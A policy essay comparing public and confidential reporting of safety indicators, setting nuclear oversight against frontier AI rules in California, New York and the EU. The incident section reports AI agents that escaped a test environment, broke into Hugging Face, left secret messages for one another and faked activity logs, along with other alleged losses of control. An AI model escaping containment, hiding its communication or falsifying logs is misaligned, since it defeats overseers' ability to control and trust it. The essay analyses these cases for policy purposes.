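# Public disclosure versus confidential submission of frontier AI risk indicators

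## What are risk indicators, and how does the US nuclear regulator publish them?

A risk indicator is a defined, regularly measured figure that signals a change in risk before or after harm occurs. Some indicators record past events, such as the number of accidents last quarter. Others give early warning, such as the share of safety equipment that fails routine tests. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, could report similar figures. Public disclosure means releasing an indicator to anyone who wants to read it, while confidential submission means filing it with a regulator that must not release it. Intermediate arrangements release only part of a figure to the public, or release it after a delay.

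The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that regulates civilian nuclear power in the United States, has published quarterly safety figures for the country's commercial reactors since 2000, but it now withholds most of what it knows about their security.

### One reactor's page

The NRC's *Quarterly Performance Summary* for Watts Bar 1, a reactor in Tennessee, is a grid that anyone can view online. It has seven headings across the top, which the NRC calls cornerstones. Four concern reactor safety: initiating events (upsets that could start an accident), mitigating systems (the equipment that would respond to one), barrier integrity (the fuel casing, cooling circuit and containment that hold radioactive material in) and emergency preparedness. Two concern radiation, one for workers and one for the public, and the last concerns security.

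Under these headings are the results of NRC inspections and the "performance indicators" that the operator reports. Each is coloured green, white, yellow or red. The legend also has codes for special cases, such as when there is too little data to calculate a value. A second page, the NRC's *Quarterly Performance Indicators*, has a chart for each indicator, with the thresholds above it and space for the operator's comments. A threshold is a value that triggers a set response when an indicator crosses it.

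The NRC's *Performance Indicators* page currently lists 17 indicators. For 16 of them, the public can look up the number used to assign the indicator's colour. For the security indicator, the public can see only whether the result is green or "greater than green".

### From the operator to the website

The NRC calls the whole arrangement the Reactor Oversight Process. It replaced a rating scheme that had a reputation for subjectivity and poor transparency, according to the NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026).

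Each quarter, plant operators calculate their own indicators and voluntarily send the data to the NRC, according to the NRC's *Plant Summaries*. The counting rules come from a guideline that the NRC writes jointly with the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, and the two settle hard cases in public meetings, as the NRC's *Performance Indicator Guidance* explains. For example, one indicator counts unplanned power changes of more than 20%. In April 2026 the industry asked about an event at the Hatch plant, where power had settled just short of a 20% change and operators then held it between roughly 78% and 82% while they managed the build-up of xenon, a gas that absorbs neutrons. The industry argued that the later xenon effects should not count, as recorded in the NRC's *Summary of the Reactor Oversight Process Bi-Monthly Public Meeting* (2026).

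NRC staff then review the submissions for completeness and accuracy, and inspectors verify the reported figures on site. The agency posts the colours and the underlying statistics, nominally in January, April, August and November, according to its *ROP Update Schedule*.

Green means performance within the expected range. The NRC describes the other three colours (white, yellow and red) differently for different readers, and the public version is a full step milder. In the *ROP Framework*, the NRC's page for the general public, yellow means a "minimal" reduction in the safety margin and red means a significant one. In its technical manual, *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024), white means a minimal reduction, yellow a significant one, and red an unacceptable loss of margin. According to the manual, some margin would remain even at red before the public faced undue risk.

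NRC staff combine the indicators with inspection findings to place each reactor in one of five columns of a table called the Action Matrix. The column determines how much attention the agency gives the reactor, according to the NRC's *Action Matrix* page and annual results.

| Column | Name | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Licensee Response | Baseline inspection only |
| 2 | Regulatory Response | Extra inspection and follow-up of repairs, run by the regional office |
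| 3 | Degraded Performance | More oversight, still run by the regional office |
| 4 | Multiple/Repetitive Degraded Cornerstone | A response from the agency's senior management |
| 5 | Unacceptable Performance | The reactor must shut down |

Under the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026), an operator stays in column 2 until the extra inspection is complete, even if the bad quarter has already dropped out of the average. If a white indicator returns to green before then, the NRC issues a "parallel" white finding in its place.

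### Unplanned shutdowns, worked through

The simplest indicator to follow is the rate of unplanned "scrams", the industry's word for rapid reactor shutdowns. It counts both automatic shutdowns and those that operators start by hand. The formula in the NRC manual is:

rate = (unplanned scrams in the last four quarters × 7,000) ÷ (hours the reactor was critical in the last four quarters)

A reactor is critical when it sustains a chain reaction. Dividing by critical hours keeps a plant from looking safe merely because it was shut down for half the year. The 7,000 hours are about a year of operation at 80% of capacity. The indicator turns white above 3.0, yellow above 6.0, and red above 25.0.

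A reactor that has three scrams in a year is rated green if it ran for 8,000 hours (a rate of 2.6) but white if it ran for only 6,000 (a rate of 3.5). Callaway, a reactor in Missouri, turned white in this way. The engineering site GlobalSpec reported that the NRC moved it to column 2 in early 2021, after three unplanned scrams in the last nine months of 2020 and fewer critical hours than normal. To be rated red, a reactor with 7,000 critical hours would need 26 scrams in a year, or one every two weeks.

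The three lines measure different things. NRC staff set the first by taking the highest value each plant had recorded and choosing a round figure that left about 95% of plants on the green side. A white result therefore marks a plant as an outlier among its peers. The second and third lines come from risk models, which estimate how often a reactor's core would be damaged. Staff set the yellow line at the scram rate that would add one core-damage accident per 100,000 years of reactor operation, and the red line at the rate that would add one per 10,000 years.

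Many indicators have no such basis in risk data. The indicator for unplanned power changes has only a white threshold, because staff could not tie it to risk data. They kept it because it had tracked plant performance well and they regard it as an early sign of more serious events, including scrams.

Industry representatives objected early on that counting manual scrams might make an operator hesitate to shut down a reactor when necessary. The NRC tested a replacement indicator for six months, concluded that it would probably miss some scrams, and kept the original.

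### What a nearly all-green table can tell the public

For 2025, the NRC (2026) put 90 of 95 reactors in column 1 and none in columns 3 to 5. The five in column 2 were Hope Creek, South Texas Project Unit 2, V.C. Summer and both reactors at Watts Bar. A year earlier, the NRC (2025) had put 85 of 94 in column 1.

This is useful to people who live near one of the five reactors. The table names the reactor, the agency publishes a letter about it, and NRC staff hold a meeting or other event for each plant where residents can ask questions. The definitions have stayed fairly stable, so the data can also be compared over decades. NRC staff made such a comparison in 2026 and found that yearly scrams since 2020 were running at about half the level of the programme's first five years, with a slight rise in the latest data.

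The table is much weaker at telling one good plant from another. Before the launch, NRC staff checked the indicators against 17 plants that senior managers had already rated as superior, average, declining or on a watch list. The indicators could generally separate the poor plants from the superior ones but did less well with those in between. Some of the poorly rated plants had design problems that no valid indicator covered. The NRC also expects a few serious events to occur with little or no warning in the indicators.

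Inspection has to fill that gap, and the 2025 results suggest that it does. At Hope Creek and V.C. Summer, the NRC issued white findings that did not come from the operators' quarterly figures. The Hope Creek operator had not promptly found and fixed water getting into the lubricating oil of an emergency diesel generator. The V.C. Summer finding concerned poor maintenance of an emergency pump, according to the NRC's *2026 Reactor Actions* (2026).

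The meaning of green has also changed. The threshold for scrams has stayed at 3.0 while scrams have halved, so a threshold that once picked out roughly the worst 5% of plants now probably picks out fewer. A reader who sees 90 green reactors cannot tell from the colours how much is due to a safer fleet and how much to an outdated threshold. The NRC has other evidence that the improvement is real. Precursor events, which bring a plant measurably closer to core damage, have fallen by about 60% in 25 years.

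### The security exception

On 9 November 2004 the Commission decided to withhold specific information on security findings and indicators to avoid helping a possible adversary. The public can still see whether a reactor's security result is green or "greater than green", but the second label covers white, yellow and red, so it does not show how serious a lapse was. Cover letters of security inspection reports remain public but omit details of the findings.

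The NRC withholds the description of its security indicator as well as the results. The public list names the indicator "Protected Area Equipment", but the NRC manual, which sets out the formula and reasoning for the others, omits both. Outsiders therefore cannot check a plant's security figure or judge whether the indicator is a good one. Instead, the NRC publishes an annual report that combines security inspection results for the whole country.

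How much detail the NRC publishes depends on what the indicator measures. It publishes poor results for pumps and scrams (rapid reactor shutdowns) in full, even when they embarrass the operator, but reports the security result only as a band, even when it is good.

### Did the reforms of 2025 and 2026 change this?

Recent efforts to reform oversight at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) have hardly changed its indicators. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 required the NRC to make its oversight more efficient, and an executive order of May 2025 directed it to cut unnecessary burdens. Staff began with the indicators, hoping that a new and broader set would let them drop some inspections. Industry representatives told them that the agency already had access to enough plant data, and staff soon decided that a wholesale revision would not bring the expected benefits. Since January 2026, the plan has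 been to review indicators one at a time.

In March 2026 the Commissioners approved a smaller inspection programme, recorded in the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026). Together with earlier changes and others proposed for security, it reduces baseline inspection hours by 38%. Inspectors will also document fewer findings of very low significance, according to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*, so the public record will include less about minor problems. The NRC still publishes the quarterly figures as before, and the public record now relies more on them.

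In April 2026 NEI proposed dropping six of the 17 indicators, the one for scrams with complications and the five that track the reliability of key safety systems. The NRC's *ROP Task Force FAQ/Whitepaper Log* (2026) listed both proposals as under review that month. In *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper*, Riti (2026) argued for the industry that the complicated-scrams indicator is unnecessary because these scrams already appear in the total, every unplanned scram prompts an NRC inspection anyway, and half of the eight formal queries about counting rules since 2022 concerned this one indicator. This is a fair argument for a regulator with inspectors on site, but the public would lose more, since the indicator is the quickest way to see whether a shutdown was routine or complicated.

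An indicator can also become obsolete. The NRC retired one that measured the reliability of warning sirens because plants were moving to a national alert system that does not need sirens. It replaced that indicator with one on the readiness of emergency facilities.

### Six candidate indicators for frontier AI

AI has no equivalent of the scram rate, but proposals for what developers might report are emerging. Six candidate indicators cover most of what has been proposed.

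| Indicator | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Serious incident count | The number of serious safety events in a quarter, such as the theft of a model or an AI system causing major harm |
| Safeguard failure rate | The share of test attempts in which a model gives dangerous help that its misuse safeguards should block |
| Monitoring coverage | The share of activity by AI agents (models that carry out tasks with some independence) inside the company that a person or automated system monitors |
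| Dangerous-capability results | Scores on tests of whether a model could give real help with, for example, a biological weapon or a cyberattack |
| Internal compute share | The share of the developer's computing power that goes to models in internal use |
| Expert review share | The share of changes to the training pipeline (the code, data and settings that produce a new model) that a human expert reviews |

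Internal use is a developer's use of its own models inside the company, often before any public release. Three of the six indicators concern internal use, because outsiders see little of it. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic, for example, had its Mythos Preview model available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. They propose a common format for the internal-use risk reports that rules in California, New York and the European Union call for. They also arrive at a split much like the NRC's, with their indicators on insider threats mainly intended for confidential filing with regulators.

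No regulator appears to collect the six as a standard set with shared definitions and thresholds. The nuclear scram rate illustrates some of the work that would take. It is useful because scrams are easy to identify and can be divided by each plant's critical hours. A raw count of AI incidents isn't adjusted for usage, so a developer with a billion users will probably have a higher count than one with a million, even if it is more careful.

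Setting thresholds for AI would be harder still. The NRC could find its 95% threshold by comparing many similar reactors, whereas only a handful of companies work at the AI frontier. Its yellow and red thresholds rest on models of core damage, but there is no accepted model for converting a safeguard failure rate into a probability of catastrophe. AI thresholds would therefore have to rely on expert judgement, which the NRC has also used. To set the threshold for emergency drills, its staff inferred from old inspection reports that crews had got 1,359 of 1,410 key actions right, or 96%, subtracted a margin for normal variation, and rounded the result up to 90%. They conceded that the statistics were not rigorous, but the threshold is still in use.

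The drill indicator is also the one most like the safeguard failure rate, because in both cases the company helps decide what the test includes. NRC staff worried that a plant could meet the 90% mark by coaching the same few people through drills every year, so they added a second indicator for the share of emergency staff who take part in drills. A safeguard failure rate would need a similar second indicator, such as the number of kinds of attack the testers tried.

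It is unclear whether a rise or a fall in internal compute share indicates greater risk. A rise could mean that a developer is testing a new model more thoroughly before release, or that it is using the model to speed up work on the next one.

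## What must AI developers publish today, and what do they file in confidence?

The AI laws now in force require developers to describe how they manage risk, report on new models, and give notice of serious incidents. No AI law requires them to publish a regular set of safety figures. California makes companies publish their safety plans but lets them report incidents confidentially. In the European Union, developers send nearly everything to a regulator, and the public gets a summary at most.

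### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties.

These larger companies must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce "catastrophic risks" and how they protect their models from theft (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The statute defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Only certain causes count, such as help with biological weapons or a model that evades its developer's control. Companies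 must review their frameworks every year and publish any material change, with their reasons for it, within 30 days.

Developers must also publish a transparency report for each new frontier model by the day of its release. For smaller developers, the report is mostly basic product information, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Larger developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The statute doesn't specify which tests to run or how to present the results, so a company can give a pass rate for one model and a paragraph of prose for the next.

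A developer may redact passages or figures from these documents before release, but only to comply with other law or to protect public safety, national security, its own cybersecurity or its trade secrets (information that has economic value because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect). The published version must describe what kind of material was removed and why, as far as those reasons allow. The developer must keep the unredacted text for five years, but the statute does not require it to send that text to the state, so officials have no routine way to check whether a redaction was justified.

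A developer that discovers a "critical safety incident" has 15 days to report it to the California Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The statute, as reproduced by the legal database CounselStack, lists only four things that the reporting form must cover, none of them a measurement: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use.

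The larger companies also send the Office summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. They do this every three months unless they notify the Office of another reasonable schedule. Only staff with a specific need to know may read these summaries.

California's public records law normally lets anyone request state documents, but it does not cover incident reports, internal-use summaries or reports from whistleblowing employees, according to the copy of the bill hosted by the law firm Sidley. Officials may share incident and employee reports with the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first weigh the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security.

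From 1 January 2027, the Office must also send the Legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised information about the incidents it has reviewed, aggregated across companies so that no single company is identifiable. This report will be the closest thing in California law to a public risk indicator, although with so few frontier developers, even a combined total may point to one of them.

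### What California counts as an incident

The yearly total will depend on the statute's definition of a critical safety incident, which has four categories:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has actually occurred
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
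- a model that deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour

Only the last category covers a warning sign. The others require someone to be hurt or something to be destroyed.

According to a California Assembly analysis, the final amendments narrowed some categories to incidents that actually result in harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also removed assessments of internal use from the documents that companies must publish, and required confidential summaries instead. Three of the six candidate indicators concern internal use, so the required public documents no longer cover them.

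It is easy to see why companies wanted the change. An assessment of internal use describes models that competitors do not yet know about.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish information about their safety protocols, as California's law does. Its deadline for reporting incidents is shorter than California's: developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred. The reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which will publish a yearly report. The shorter deadline warns officials sooner, but the first report will probably contain less information.

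Illinois's SB 315 imposes similar duties and adds an annual audit. *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), reports that both states drew on SB 53. Other states that copy SB 53 are likely to copy its division between public plans and confidential incident reports too.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act puts special duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models. Article 55 requires these companies to track and document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine companies until August 2026, as Tech Policy Press reported. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide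 annual turnover.

Most of the detail is in the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, which companies sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI signed in 2025. A company that signs the Code's safety and security chapter sends the AI Office its full safety framework and, for each new model, a Model Report. The report contains the company's risk assessment, its test results, its safeguards and its reasons for judging the model acceptable to release.

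The public receives much less. Companies publish summaries of the framework and the Model Reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. Each company is the first to judge whether a summary is necessary, so two signatories with similar models could reasonably publish very different amounts. The Act's own publication duty covers the content used to train a model, not risk.

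Officials cannot fill the gap by releasing the information they hold, because Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else who helps apply the law to protect trade secrets and other confidential information.

Under the Code, a company has two days to file a first report on a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. It then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident.

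The Code also covers near misses, which the Act does not mention. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) points out that companies must consider near misses when they identify risks, reassess their frameworks and update their Model Reports. They do not have to report each one. Signatories should therefore already have records of events that fell just short of harm, similar to the precursor events the NRC counts, but no outsider sees a total.

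A press release issued for Senator Scott Wiener, the author of SB 53, on the California Senate website contrasts the bill with the EU law, saying that EU companies disclose their safety plans privately to an agency. That is a fair description of the safety plans, but under both laws incident reports go to officials who keep them confidential.

| Regime | What the public sees | What goes to a regulator | Deadline for a first incident report |
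|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Safety framework; report on each new model; yearly combined incident information from 2027 | Incident reports; summaries of internal-use risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at imminent risk |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Information on safety protocols; yearly report by the state | Incident reports | 72 hours |
| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | Summaries of the framework and Model Reports, where necessary | Full framework; full Model Reports; incident reports | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

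### The White House Accord

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. On 29 September 2026, leading AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits the companies to stronger internal oversight and independent audits. The accord is nonbinding, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said the companies would still have to make the commitments more specific.

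Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

The reported terms do not require a company to publish indicators, incidents or an auditor's findings. The January standards could still call for publication, but their stated subject is what happens inside the company.

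The Accord is also unlikely to displace state law. SB 53 lets California accept compliance with a federal rule or guidance document in place of its own incident reporting, but only if the federal version is at least substantially equivalent, which a pledge about audits and internal controls would not be.

### Who learned of the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident?

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into some of its systems. The company did not yet know which model was responsible, according to the programmer Willison. Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that the agent had run on OpenAI models, which had left a test environment during an internal evaluation. One of the models was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

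No AI law obliged OpenAI to make that announcement. The company wrote that it was sharing early findings to help defenders understand what had happened. It also notified the maker of the software through which the models had reached the internet, and began notifying the owners of accounts the models had used on other services. Hugging Face needed no notice of the break-in because its staff had detected it and begun to contain it before the two companies' teams made contact.

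Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, testified at a legislative hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. This is hard to dispute for most of the statute's categories, since nobody was hurt.

It is less clear whether the incident fell under the deception category. According to Mission Local, the research organisation METR found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. The statute excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it, but OpenAI had designed this test to measure hacking skill. A regulator reading the law broadly could have called the incident reportable if it also found that the behaviour showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

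The public would have learned nothing from a report to the state, however, because the Office would have received a short description exempt from the public records law. Voluntary disclosure gave the public far more information. By the end of July, OpenAI had published an account and several updates, and Hugging Face had published a 23-page report (Fortune, 2026). In late August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, published an independent investigation.

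OpenAI limited that investigation to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. At its request, the researchers also agreed not to assess how well its safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated the incident. The public therefore learned much more about the models' conduct than about the company's.

In Europe, OpenAI informed the AI Office of the incident, according to Bastians and Herbosch (2026). Their paper, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Act made this incident reportable but may not cover future ones. The Office later judged the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient. It sent both companies formal requests for information on security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026),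 which summarises a Euronews report. The Anthropic request followed a separate incident in which one of its models gained access to three outside organisations. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers models that escape during testing, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

Two other OpenAI incidents show how little the public learns from the EU process. After the company's agents took over a German wiki, OpenAI filed a serious incident report with the Commission. The Commission confirmed that it had the report but would not say when it had arrived or which provision it fell under, Hennis writes. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed OpenAI had filed no formal report on the other incident, known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company. In both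 cases, the public learned through the press whether OpenAI had filed a report.

American officials who had no AI-specific duty to rely on used their general powers. Fifteen states were demanding information from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation, served a subpoena and sued on 16 November, alleging that OpenAI had misled the public and run its business in a way that amounted to a public nuisance. OpenAI replied that it has made "an extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem, including detailed technical and independent reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

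The suit also made a new figure public, alleging that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). It alleges that the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about and answered subpoenas largely with public material and redacted messages.

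By then OpenAI had published a different number, announcing on 30 September that it had notified 100 third parties about misbehaviour by its models, Duball reported. That figure counts organisations the models had affected, while the lawsuit's figure counts losses of control. The Hugging Face incident does not count under SB 53, as the Office of Emergency Services reads the law. All of these numbers could be accurate, but readers cannot reconcile them because there is no agreed definition of an incident.

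### Proposals for wider reporting

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it asked California to broaden the law by requiring developers to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. The change would cover the stage at which OpenAI's own models had escaped. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes an expert who thinks the request could help OpenAI keep its lead, since smaller competitors would find the monitoring harder to afford.

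In November 2026, advisers convened by Governor Newsom recommended expanded incident reporting, state safety standards, independent testing throughout a model's development, and the power to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The summary of the proposals also calls for transparency about the use of AI to automate AI research, but its line on incidents does not specify who would read the additional reports. The new duties would need legislation.

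The Carnegie report, published eight days earlier, also focuses on what reaches the government. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as a "trust but verify" law, under which companies design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, and public bodies check that evidence. They conclude that California must ensure that officials receive enough information on serious incidents, and they treat how to sort incoming reports as one of the main choices still to make. One of the report's writers now works at the Office of Emergency Services and another at Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

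Both sets of proposals would probably have alerted the state to the Hugging Face incident, but neither requires the state to tell the public what it learns, apart from the yearly combined report.

### How close is this to quarterly figures?

The six candidate indicators fare very differently under the present rules.

| Indicator | What must become public | What must go to a regulator |
|---|---|---|
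| Serious incident count | A yearly combined report in California from 2027 | Individual incidents in California, New York (from 2027) and the EU |
| Safeguard failure rate | No required figure; companies may include one in a report on a new model | Evidence on safeguards in EU Model Reports, with no standard rate |
| Monitoring coverage | Nothing | No required figure; may appear in California's internal-use summaries |
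| Dangerous-capability results | A summary for each new model from California's larger developers | Fuller results in EU Model Reports |
| Internal compute share | Nothing | No required figure |
| Expert review share | Nothing | No required figure |

Dangerous-capability results are the best covered, but companies report them when they release a model, which may happen twice in one quarter and not at all in the next. Companies also choose their own tests, so two reports from the same developer may not be comparable, unlike a reactor's scram rates.

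The incident count in California's report looks most like a nuclear indicator, but unlike the NRC's scram rate, it won't be broken down by company, will appear only once a year and, as the law stands, won't be adjusted for usage. The definition of an incident also leaves out most events that don't cause injury. If the Office keeps to its reading of the law, the first report could record no incidents for a year in which one developer allegedly lost control of its agents more than 80 times.

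California's confidential summary of the risks from a company's internal use of its models is the only quarterly filing, though a company can choose a different schedule. Each company writes the summary in its own terms. If every company answered a standard set of questions, the summaries could become something like the data that nuclear operators send to the NRC. The state could then decide separately how much to publish.

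That step may not require a new statute, since AI developers could agree on common definitions and file voluntarily, as nuclear operators do. But nuclear operators are regulated by an agency that licenses their plants and can order a reactor to shut down. California has no comparable power over a model in development, and its advisers did not propose emergency shutdown authority until November.

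## Does publishing safety figures make companies safer?

In several careful studies, hospitals, workplaces and mines became safer after their safety records were published, usually because people with influence over them were paying attention. Other organisations kept their figures looking good in ways that harmed the public. No comparable study of AI developers appears to exist, so any conclusion about them has to rely on analogy.

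### The chain from a figure to safer conduct

Publishing a safety figure can make a company safer only if people see the figure, understand it and can act on it, and the company responds, either to a bad figure or to the prospect of one. In the textbook example, a diner sees a B hygiene grade in a restaurant window, knows that an A would be better and eats next door, so the owner cleans the kitchen.

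Customers have less reason to act on safety figures for AI than for restaurants. Diners want to avoid food poisoning, but the worst harms from a frontier model would fall mostly on people who don't use it. Someone who switches to a more careful developer is no safer from a cyberattack that a criminal runs with the careless developer's model. Businesses that let AI agents work inside their own systems have more of their own safety at stake, and a large buyer could ask for safety figures before signing a contract.

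Investors could sell their shares or pressure the directors, but only if they expect incidents to cost the company money. Insurers could charge careless developers more, though they have only a short record of AI incidents to price the risk with. Legislators can change the rules, but only slowly. Researchers cannot directly pressure a company, but everyone else depends on them to explain the figures and compare developers. Staff may have the most leverage, because developers compete for a small pool of skilled people. Staff can also compare a published figure with what they see at work.

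### Public reports against private ones

The closest test of whether publishing a safety figure does more good than sharing it privately comes from hospitals in Wisconsin. In 2001 the Alliance, a group of employers that buys health care together, published a report on deaths and complications at 24 hospitals around Madison. For each area of care, it rated every hospital as better than expected, as expected or worse than expected, after adjusting for how ill the hospital's patients were.

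Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler (2003) tested the report's effect in *Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?* They randomly divided the state's other 98 general hospitals into two groups. Each hospital in one group received a confidential report on its own results, and those in the other group received nothing.

About nine months later, the researchers asked all the hospitals what they were doing to improve. In maternity care, those in the public report averaged 3.4 of seven possible improvement activities, against 2.5 for those with a private report and 2.0 for those with none. The gap was much wider among the 34 hospitals that had scored badly. Their main problem was heavy bleeding after delivery, and 88% of the poor scorers in the public report were working on it, compared with 9% of those with no report. The figure was only 27% for those with a private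 report, although they knew just as much about their own results.

Those accounts came from the hospitals themselves, but *Hospital Performance Reports* (Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler, 2005) examined patient outcomes two years after the report. Of the eight hospitals whose poor maternity scores the Alliance had published, only one still had a poor score. Among the other hospitals that had scored poorly, about two-thirds of those given a private report still had poor scores, as did almost as large a share of those given no report.

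The 24 public hospitals were not a random group, and years of dealing with the Alliance may have made them more responsive. The result also depends on the method. When the researchers adjusted for hospital size across all the hospitals, private reports did as well as public ones, and both did better than no report. Public reports came out ahead again only when the researchers dropped one large hospital, which favours publication because it was the only one in the public group whose rating had fallen. Public reports therefore have a fairly clear advantage for hospitals that started with poor scores, but their advantage for the rest is uncertain.

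The researchers found no shift from low-rated to high-rated hospitals in 2,234 hospital stays, and only 4% of the people who had come across the report used it in the first months to choose or recommend a hospital. Wisconsin doctors mostly practise at a single hospital, so a patient who switched hospitals would usually have needed a new doctor too. But people remembered the ratings. Before the report, 40% could name a poorly rated hospital. Just afterwards, 63% of those who had come across it could, and 46% still could two years later. Managers of hospitals with poor scores had expected the report to hurt their public image but not their market share.

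This is encouraging for AI, where customers are also unlikely to leave over a safety figure, because it means reputation alone can be enough. Hibbard and colleagues thought reputation would work only if the publisher distributes the report widely, the hospitals expect another one within a year or two, and readers can see at once who is best and worst. The Alliance put its report in the local newspaper and listed the hospitals in order of performance. The NRC's reactor table is published regularly and is easy to find, but it is nearly all green, so it singles out only a few plants at the bottom.

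Managers in the public group also trusted the report least. They rated its validity 2.1 out of 5, compared with 2.6 among managers who received private reports, and those with the worst maternity scores were the most critical. Hibbard and colleagues suggested that hospitals might object less if the first round of results stayed private. AI developers could also have a private first round, which would also expose faulty definitions before anyone drew conclusions from the results.

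### Putting the figure where people already look

US mine owners' safety records were already public when Congress made some owners publish them again, so the requirement is an unusually clean test of whether it matters that people see a figure. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, to include their mines' safety violations and deaths in their regular financial reports. They must also file a notice when they receive certain orders from the mine-safety regulator, according to the SEC's *Mine Safety Disclosure* (2011).

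The economist Hans Christensen and three co-authors compared these companies' mines with mines whose owners did not have to file. The new reports led to about 11% fewer safety citations and 13% fewer injuries, according to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*. Investors seem to have noticed, since a company's value fell by 0.39% on average when it disclosed an imminent danger order, which signals a particularly serious breach. Woody reports in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change* that the safety gains came with a significant fall in labour productivity.

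The most likely explanation is that investors read financial reports and had not been looking up mine records elsewhere. But the two sets of mines may have differed in other ways, and registered companies may have had other reasons to become more careful after 2010.

Diners also respond to where safety information appears. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study with the review site Yelp and the City of San Francisco, found that showing restaurants' hygiene scores on Yelp cut purchase intentions by 12% for low scorers relative to higher ones. An alert shown only for restaurants with serious violations cut purchase intentions by another 9%. Restaurants that received an alert were less likely to receive a second one.

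Few investors or customers are likely to read the safety frameworks and model reports that California requires. An incident count in a financial report, near the revenue figures, might change companies' behavior more than another framework would. It would cover only developers that file financial reports, and outsiders would still need a way to tell whether the count was high.

### Readers who can push back

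Publicity does little to improve safety if its readers have no power over the company. The best evidence comes from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace-safety regulator. In 2009, OSHA began sending a press release to local newspapers and trade publications whenever an inspection led to a penalty of at least $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the others.

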